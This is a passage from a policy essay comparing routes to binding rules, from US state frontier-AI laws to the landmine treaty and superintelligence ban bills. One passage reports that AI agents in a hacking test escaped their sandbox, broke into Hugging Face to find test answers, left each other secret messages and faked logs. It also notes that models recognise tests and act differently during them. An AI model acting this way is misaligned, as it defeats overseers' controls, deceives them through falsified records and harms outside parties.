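The amendment removed most of the provisions that SB 53 also lacks, but it added an office that can make rules, including further requirements on reporting and publication. The large developers pay for the office. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

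Illinois restored the outside audit with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports the signing and says that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of a fierce lobbying campaign against the bill. The law starts to apply in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

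A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The auditor must see unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor can therefore report that a company broke its framework, but has no mandate to fail a framework whose commitments are too weak.

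| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must do | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | 16 companies that signed | Test, secure and report on new models | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies that signed | Publish a framework; hold back models whose risks exceed its thresholds | Nobody | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | Follow a framework, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission, through the AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
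| California SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE, as amended 2026 | Same thresholds | The same, but report within 72 hours | Attorney General, with the new office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Same thresholds | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |

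### Companies rewrite their policies

SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes under the law, which may not contain its most ambitious promises. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its responsible scaling policy separate and voluntary. The state can probably penalize Anthropic for violating the compliance framework but not for violating the scaling policy.

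In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and withdrew its promise to stop training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace. The argument has some force, but it is also a reason to put the duty to pause into law, so that it applies to competitors too.

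The Future of Life Institute, which rates nine AI companies in a regular safety index, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits, KQED reports. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for strict limits on AI, but Anthropic's change is on the public record.

### The first tests of SB 53

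OpenAI was accused of violating SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI itself had placed in a high-risk category. Critics said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards that were missing, and OpenAI answered that the framework did not require them for this model. The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had meant by the framework's wording, and the dispute produced no public finding.

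A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers without ordinary internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to outside software, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the episode the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

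California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside tests designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

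The state's reading is debatable. According to a METR investigation described by Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion does not obviously apply. Someone would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law includes no way to measure that. New York's original definition, which included the critical failure of technical controls, would have fit the case better, though it also required evidence of increased risk.

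OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The two groups also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Illinois-style audits might not have prevented the hack, but an auditor would not have needed OpenAI's permission to examine how the company followed its own framework.

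California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. SB 53 requires frameworks to address the risks of internal use, so the state could still ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state does not appear to have imposed any SB 53 penalty by early December 2026.

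OpenAI's handling of an upcoming model, Astra, is one encouraging sign that frameworks can change behaviour. Less than a month after the disclosure, the company said that Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security improved (Fortune, 2026). ARC Evals proposed this mechanism, although outsiders know of the pause only from OpenAI. The company also now wants a tougher SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

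### The threat of a federal override

Congress could replace all three state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, then dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and proposed restricting federal money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law overriding state rules. Congress had not done so by November, when the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described the federal government as still grappling with these questions.

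The administration has become more interested in the dangers of AI since April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws. In June it set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models before release. But it has left it to the states to require developers to keep safety frameworks.

State legislators have prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits, but Congress could override that condition along with the rest of the state's law. A federal copy of SB 53 that did so could remove the audit requirement, the strongest in the United States, while appearing to spread the rules nationwide. Americans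 for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes that outcome, arguing that transparency alone is not enough.

California and Illinois both bar their cities from regulating how frontier developers handle catastrophic risk. A city in either state therefore could not pass its own ordinance on that risk, as Cambridge, Massachusetts did for recombinant DNA in 1977.

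### Did the law only copy the companies?

CSIS finds that the most demanding American bills failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. California's legislators nearly acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, which state that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. On this view, the companies wrote their own rules and the states added a small fine. The removal of stricter provisions supports this view. Legislators in both California and New York dropped audit requirements after opposition, New York cut its penalties by 90%, and no state has revived the shutdown requirement. Companies also remained free to weaken their commitments, and several did.

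The opposite view is that lawmakers have to start with practices that work and strengthen them as they learn. *Trust but Verify* warns that acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and calls for California to build up its capacity to verify what companies claim. Even a law that copies a voluntary pledge changes something, because a pledge binds only those who sign it. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges, and the results ranged from 13% to 83%, so a duty that covers every large developer could raise the worst performers considerably. SB 53's ban on misleading statements and its protection for employees also have no equivalent in a voluntary pledge.

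Both sides rely on companies' tests to reveal dangerous abilities. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that relying on these tests becomes less safe as models improve, because recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Publishing everything about the test would not fix that. Rost worked alone in rating six arrangements and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, but the agents that falsified their logs at OpenAI give some reason to take it seriously.

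The states' 2025 laws did copy industry. The evidence that the rules are gradually getting stronger comes mainly from later developments, especially the Illinois audit, and is still thin. NIH also began with a text written by scientists, but it could reject inadequate precautions and set a numerical safety standard for disabled bacteria. No state official can yet tell an AI company that its threshold is too high. A bill in the New York State Senate, from the sponsor of the RAISE Act, would move in that direction by requiring the new office to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028.

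## Campaigns for a ban: landmines and superintelligence

California, New York and Illinois let AI developers decide how dangerous a model may be. Some campaigners want governments to forbid the most dangerous systems instead. Their most encouraging precedent is the campaign against antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. A coalition with no central office, launched in 1992, persuaded 121 governments to sign a ban in December 1997. The campaign to ban superintelligence has allies in the British Parliament, the US Congress and the United Nations but has not yet won a binding rule anywhere.

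### A coalition with no office

Landmines remain dangerous for decades after a war ends. By the early 1990s tens of millions of them lay in dozens of countries, where they killed and maimed farmers, children and returning refugees. Mines repeatedly forced charities working there to change their plans. According to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a history published with the Nobel Peace Prize, six organisations formally launched the campaign in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. By 1997 more than 1,000 groups in over 60 countries had joined.

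Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, writes in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) that the founders chose this loose structure deliberately, because without a secretariat no member could leave the work to headquarters. The groups met regularly to agree on their next steps, and each then did whatever suited its own country and expertise. They kept in touch mainly by fax and telephone, and did not fully switch to email until well into 1996.

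The campaign does not appear to have been a legal person in 1997. It described itself as a flexible network, and Williams worked for one of its members, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. This caused trouble when the Nobel Committee split the 1997 prize equally between Williams and the campaign, giving each about £300,000. *Dispute freezes Nobel landmine cash* (Karacs, 1998) reported that the campaign could not spend any of its share until the members settled who controlled it.

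Until then the campaign had managed without a legal identity because its members had their own. Human Rights Watch could employ researchers, a mine-clearing charity could sign contracts, and each paid for its own part of the work. A legal identity would not have let the campaign sign the treaty, since only governments could do that.

### How the campaign won a treaty

The member groups had evidence that governments found hard to dismiss. They fitted artificial limbs, cleared fields and resettled refugees, so they could describe from experience what mines did to civilians. In April 1996, 15 retired American commanders also backed a ban in an open letter to President Bill Clinton. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War.

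The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already restricted the use of mines but did not ban them. Its members make decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a change. A conference to review the treaty ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter restrictions but no ban. That spring the campaign had asked sympathetic governments to identify themselves and meet separately in Geneva. Some campaigners feared that the governments would take over the effort and weaken it. But at the third meeting, as the review conference closed, Canada offered to host talks on how to achieve a ban.

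Officials went to talks in Ottawa in October 1996 expecting to leave with a plan, but Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged them to negotiate a simple and unambiguous treaty within a year. Williams recalls that even governments in favour of a ban were horrified. But they had just signed a declaration supporting one and could not easily refuse.

Governments negotiated the treaty in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block it. The United States wanted an exception for mines in Korea and more time to comply. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. Campaigners could attend and speak but not vote. Williams thinks their presence made it harder for governments to trade away parts of the ban, and says the final treaty was stronger than the draft. Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa fourteen months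 after Axworthy's challenge.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time to clear it. They must also punish violations under their own criminal law. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the treaty has strong obligation and high precision but little delegation. Members report on their progress every year and can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of cheating, but no court can fine its government. The campaign does much of the monitoring through Landmine Monitor, an annual report it set up in 1998.

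### What the treaty achieved, and who left

Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013. The treaty probably accounts for only part of that decline, because several wars also ended in that period. UN News (2025) reports 6,279 casualties in 2024, or about 17 a day, the highest total in four years. Civilians made up 90% of them. The casualty figures include people killed or injured by unexploded shells and cluster bombs, which the treaty does not cover.

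Many recent casualties occurred in countries outside the treaty. Syria had the most in 2025, with 1,602, followed by Myanmar with 745, according to provisional figures in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026). Neither country is a member. Afghanistan, a member since 2003, came third with 497, so joining does not quickly make a country safe. But more than half of the members that still have mined land reduced it in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor.

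Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members of the Ottawa landmine treaty in late 2025 and 31 countries outside it. China, Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan have never joined, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* (2026). Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

Five members of the Mine Ban Treaty that border Russia have left because of its war in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said that leaving would let the country reintroduce the mines for its defence.

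A member of the Mine Ban Treaty cannot complete its withdrawal while it is fighting a war, so Ukraine has tried to "suspend" the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful, but nobody has been able to make Ukraine comply, and few governments want to press a country under invasion. The treaty still has about 160 members, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left when they felt they most needed antipersonnel mines.

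### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter said outsiders should be able to verify the pause but did not name anyone to do so.

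Biologists had observed their 1974 moratorium, but no major AI developer observed the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and Musk launched a rival AI company a few months later. The 1974 letter came from biologists who were stopping some of their own work and asking colleagues to join them. Most signatories of the 2023 letter did not train frontier models, and the companies that did had investors and competitors to consider.

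The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asked for more and set no time limit. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement was only about 30 words long, which made it easy for people with little else in common to support, but it did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed or who would punish violators.

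Two younger groups do much of the campaigning. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers and protests and wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI, a British non-profit, focuses on legislators and drafts laws for them. Both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. As in the landmine campaign, most of the organisations in this alliance exist for other purposes.

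### The British bill

ControlAI first worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment that would have given ministers a legal "kill switch" for dangerous AI. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged the government to stop anyone developing superintelligence in Britain and to push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September Sobel introduced a full bill that ControlAI had drafted. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

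The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by the campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, regardless of how intelligent it is. Nobody has built such a system, so the draft also restricts the steps that might lead to one.

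Suppose a company in London trains a programming model and finds it much better than the previous one at breaking into computers. The draft lists skill at cyberattacks as one of four "precursor skills", along with manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as weapons, so a court would presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. If the company had ignored precautions the Home Secretary prescribed, such as filtering its training data, that would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

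If the company then let the model design and run the experiments for its successor, without a person approving each main stage in advance, that would be a separate crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence. An individual could face life imprisonment, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would also have to order the model destroyed. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

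To check compliance, the Home Secretary's inspectors could enter a company's offices, run its models themselves and forbid its staff to watch, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the test. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who used it and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop work for six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. The ban would cover only work carried out at least partly in Britain, so the draft requires the government to seek a worldwide treaty and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least every six months.

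More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also want Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to build a "coalition of the willing", which is close to what Canada did in 1996.

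The government answered that the bill was not the right approach. It is considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers do not deny that there is a problem. In the AI minister's official statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend, including in tests by the government's AI Security Institute. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill has not become law.

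### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligent AI in early September 2026 and introduced the bill on September 23 with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Some employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

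Bernie Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises, quoting earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work on models that became too capable for their safeguards. The bill therefore revives the part of ARC Evals' proposal that the state laws left out, but it replaces the conditional pause with an immediate one that would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need the agency's approval before deploying an advanced system.

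*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor developers and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

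The word "matches" makes the American definition much broader than the British one. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman is right, the permanent ban might cover a product already on sale, even if it could not defeat a police force.

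Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Some supporters prefer to target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" on this for the new Congress. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

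### The appeals at the United Nations

Governments discussed the danger at the UN General Assembly the week Sanders introduced the bill. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the head of the Future of Life Institute, lists the main events. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". That day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better incident reporting.

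None of these appeals asked for a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre welcomed them but wanted every country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm and stop development of recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to bar from their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Who would verify it | Position in early December 2026 |
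|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Not named | No major developer paused |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not named | More than 100,000 signatures, no legal effect |
| British bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, deliberate work to improve dangerous skills, and AI research by AI systems with little human approval | Home Secretary's inspectors | Introduced; government opposed |
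| American bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and systems with traits that could lead to it; a pause on other advanced AI | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced; unlikely to pass |
| 22-country declaration, September 2026 | No specific system; AI must stay under human control | Not named | Adopted, no penalties |

### The case against a ban

Opponents of the American bill have a strong argument against its wording. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Sanders and Casar had said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw models that companies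 already use. Schlangen adds that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement and would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Supporters could accept that result, since they also want an immediate pause. But they would have to defend banning existing products, which is much harder than defending a ban on a hypothetical machine. Prohibiting only finished superintelligence would be simpler to justify, but a regulator might not recognise the system until it was too late to control. The British draft deals with this better than the American bill. Deliberately working to improve a dangerous skill would be a crime, but an unintended improvement would only help prosecutors prove recklessness.

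The usual political objection is that China would continue while the United States stopped. British ministers made a similar argument against ControlAI's kill switch, saying that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still build or use it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Sanders replies that the United States and China would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. Both bills would commit their governments to seeking such an agreement, but neither would delay the domestic ban until one was reached.

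A third group of critics doubts the danger itself. Some argue that talk of an AI apocalypse advertises the industry's products by making them sound extraordinarily powerful, and that politicians should deal with the harm AI does now. The charge of hype fits some company statements, but not researchers who endorse a ban on their own employers' most ambitious work.

A ban could also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Narayan told MPs that AI could speed up discoveries in medicine and that Britain should not watch the next technological revolution happen elsewhere. Aguirre and Sobel answer that developers could still make controllable AI tools for science and medicine. This is more plausible for a ban on superintelligence alone than for the American pause, which would delay all kinds of advanced systems until a new agency, not yet created, had written its rules.

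### How well the landmine model fits

The landmine campaign could point to people already injured by mines. Campaigners against superintelligence are warning about a system that does not exist, and the worst incidents so far, such as the hack of Hugging Face, have killed nobody. These campaigners have insiders on their side, much as the landmine campaign had retired generals. But a government can accept the evidence of past incidents and reasonably conclude that it needs better security and reporting, as the British government has, rather than a ban.

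Armies could also give up antipersonnel mines without losing much, because they still had artillery, fences and anti-vehicle mines. The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some countries found even this loss too great once Russia had invaded a neighbour. A country that believed superintelligence would decide the next war would have a far stronger reason to stay out of a ban or leave it. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 and helped to lead the declaration on human control of AI eight months later.

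The most important difference is that a landmine ban can protect people even if major powers stay out. If Cambodia gives up mines, its farmers become safer whatever Russia does. The landmine campaign could therefore fail to win US support in Oslo and still save many lives. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe that one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone. If they are right, a treaty with 160 members would give little protection if it left out the United States and China, which have the leading developers.

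The small number of developers is also an advantage. A workshop can make a landmine for a few dollars, and dozens of countries used to produce them. Training a frontier AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors would have far fewer places to watch, at least until cheaper methods spread. A ban might need the agreement of only a handful of governments, although those governments would have the most to give up.

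For that reason, the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is probably a closer model than the Ottawa treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of certain ranges, and each let the other's inspectors visit its sites. Neither had to trust the other or give up a weapon that the other kept. The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. Public campaigns had helped put pressure on both governments and their allies, but the two leaders could make the deal without a bloc of smaller countries.

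Smaller countries could still influence companies by restricting access to their markets, as Aguirre proposes. A coalition that included Britain and the European Union could bar a developer from selling there unless it accepted inspections, even if the developer's own government had signed nothing. This would resemble browser makers' control over certificate issuers, and companies might accept inspections because they want foreign customers. It would have little effect on a secret military project, or on a company that used its best model only for its own research.

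## How the cases compare and which routes carry legitimacy

Much like the other movements, the campaigns for a ban began with a norm and no power to punish anyone who broke it. The table shows the number of years from the first public statement of each norm to the first rule that carried a penalty.

| Case | Who wrote the norm | Legal person that carried it | Who enforces it | Penalty | Years to a binding rule | What dropped out |
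|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, in letters and at Asilomar | National Academy of Sciences | NIH | Loss of grants | 3 (1973–76) | Reach: the pause addressed all scientists, the Guidelines only institutions with NIH money |
| Web certificates (398-day limit) | Browser makers and some issuers | Each browser maker; the Forum is not a legal person | Browser makers | Loss of trust in the browser | 3 (2017–20) | The issuers' consent |
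| Vulnerability disclosure | Hackers, then CERT/CC | Carnegie Mellon University, later Google | Finders; the British government | Publication; fines up to £10 million or 4% of revenue | Under 1 for publication deadlines, 24 for British fines | The deadline for a fix and the finder's freedom to publish |
| Open-source software | Volunteers and foundations | Foundations such as Eclipse | Authorities in EU countries | Manufacturers: up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; stewards: no fine | 3 for manufacturers' reporting, nearly 5 for the rest | Detailed security practices, which the law leaves to standards or choice |
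| Formal standards (EN 18286) | Experts on the committee JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC | Regulators under the AI Act | Having to prove compliance another way | 5 to citation (2021–26); the duties start in December 2027 | ISO's definition of risk |
| Frontier AI frameworks | ARC Evals and AI companies | ARC Evals (now METR) and the companies | State attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation in California | 2 to signature (2023–25) | The duty to pause; outside audits, except in Illinois |
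| Landmines | A network of charities | Members such as Human Rights Watch | Each member government | Prosecution under national law | 5 to signature (1992–97) | Little |
| Superintelligence | Campaign groups | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI | Nobody yet | None | No rule after 3 | Nothing yet |

The dates depend partly on which event is chosen as the start. Starting the open-source software case with OpenSSF's first security tools in 2020, instead of the foundations' protest letter in 2023, would add three years.

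In every case that produced a binding rule, the enforcer held its power before the movement arrived. NIH already paid for most of the research, browser makers already chose which issuers to trust, and the EU already regulated products. The movements supplied the text of a rule and reasons to adopt it. Vulnerability finders enforced their own deadlines, also with a power they already had, since anyone can publish what they know. Campaigners against superintelligence have not found a willing enforcer, and the American bill would have to create one.

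Which parts of a norm are left out of the binding rule depends largely on the enforcer's leverage and on who can block the rule. NIH's leverage was money, so its rules applied only where it provided funding. Software makers disliked that people who found flaws were free to publish them, and no rule backed by fines includes that freedom. A duty to pause would have burdened AI developers more than anything else in the original proposal, and none of the three state laws contains one. The landmine campaign lost the least of its norm because the governments that wanted exceptions had no veto in Oslo.

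California's law was the quickest in the table and required the least change, because the leading AI companies had published frameworks before it required them. Disclosure took longest to reach a fine, probably because finders could punish slow companies without a law.

### Ranking the six routes

In this table, 1 is the best rank. Each rank is a judgement based on one or two cases, so different cases could change the order, especially in the middle.

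| Route | Input | Throughput | Output | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 1 | 2 | 5 | SB 53, Cyber Resilience Act |
| Treaty | 2 | 4 | 2 | Landmine ban |
| Reference to a standard | 3 | 6 | 6 | EN 18286 |
| Imitation by regulators | 4 | 5 | 3 | CISA's disclosure directive |
| Funding condition | 5 | 1 | 4 | NIH Guidelines |
| Control of a market | 6 | 3 | 1 | Browser root programs |

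Statutes rank first on input legitimacy because voters can remove the legislators who pass them. Treaties bind only governments that agree to them, although some of those governments do not answer to voters. Harmonised standards fill in general requirements that legislators have approved. Voters have less control over an agency that copies a norm or attaches it to a grant, and NIH's condition also covers research that taxpayers do not fund. Browser makers rank last because neither website owners nor users choose them.

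Some cases don't fit that order. NIH, acting without a statute, gave outsiders a more direct say than most statutes do. California's elected legislature passed SB 53 but left each company to write the promises that the law enforces.

NIH ranks first on throughput legitimacy because its consultation was open and the RAC included non-scientists. Legislatures also work in public, but in New York the governor negotiated the most important changes after the vote. Browser makers publish ballots and incident reports but make the final decision themselves. At Oslo, campaigners could speak but not vote. An agency can drop a norm it adopted on its own authority, as the Justice Department could with its promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers. CEN and CENELEC rank last because outsiders cannot read the working drafts or learn whom the experts represent. The IETF makes standards in the open,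 so the problem lies in the European bodies' procedures rather than in standard-setting.

Output is the hardest to judge because several of the laws have barely taken effect. Browser makers blocked eMudhra's weak keys within days. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed tens of millions of mines, and agencies under CISA's directive fixed most confirmed flaws. No laboratory reported an escape under the NIH Guidelines, but the danger proved smaller than biologists had feared, so the rules may deserve little credit. No state appears to have fined anyone under the AI laws. The European standards came so late that legislators had to postpone the rules that depended on them.

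Statute and market control have almost opposite strengths and weaknesses in legitimacy, which supports Scharpf's view that input and output legitimacy often trade off. The browser makers also provide some evidence for Schmidt's view that the kinds of legitimacy can reinforce one another. Their public records make it easier for outsiders to check issuers, and an outside researcher caught the eMudhra fault.

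### Must elected bodies authorise the rule?

Some critics would reject most of these routes. Steven Bernstein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, notes that people who believe legitimate order comes only from sovereignty and constitutions object to the very idea of "global governance" outside the state. *The legitimacy of transnational governance*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, raises a related worry that international coalitions can dilute the United Nations principle of one state, one vote.

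The Entrust case shows why people hold this view. If a regulator rather than Google had judged the company unreliable, Entrust could probably have appealed.

Even a rule backed by elected authority may be unacceptable to the people under it. American states allow courts to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld its use with restrictions. Rost rates the arrangement as strained on legitimacy because defendants cannot inspect the program or challenge its inputs. The Food and Drug Administration's approval of medical AI does better because qualified outsiders can review the evidence. Across six arrangements, Rost found the most consistent strain on legitimacy and on people's ability to contest decisions that affect them. This tentative pattern suggests that a right to see and challenge the reasons for a decision matters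 in addition to a vote.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, makes the deeper objection that starting with democratic legitimacy decides in advance what legitimacy requires. On this argument, the requirements depend on which communities have to accept an institution and on the wider norms they hold.

The critics' view is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which elected bodies need not write or approve every rule but must be able to override any of them. The EU overrode the browser makers in 2024, though only on identity labels. That amounts to a limited kind of authorisation, at least for Europeans. It does little for a small country whose parliament could pass such a law but could not realistically make Google follow it.

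### Can an open procedure be enough?

In their 2007 article *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, Bernstein and Benjamin Cashore, a specialist in forest policy, argue that a private body can earn the right to rule without getting it from a government. They define political legitimacy as "the acceptance of shared rule by a community as appropriate and justified". The Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor* reprinted the article in 2011.

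The main example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental and social groups created in 1993 after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. The Council writes rules for managing forests, and outside auditors certify the companies that follow them. Environmental, social and economic members vote in separate chambers of equal weight so that business cannot dominate, and governments have no formal role. Companies choose whether to join, but they must follow the rules once they have joined.

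Bernstein and Cashore drew on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, to describe how such a body gains authority:

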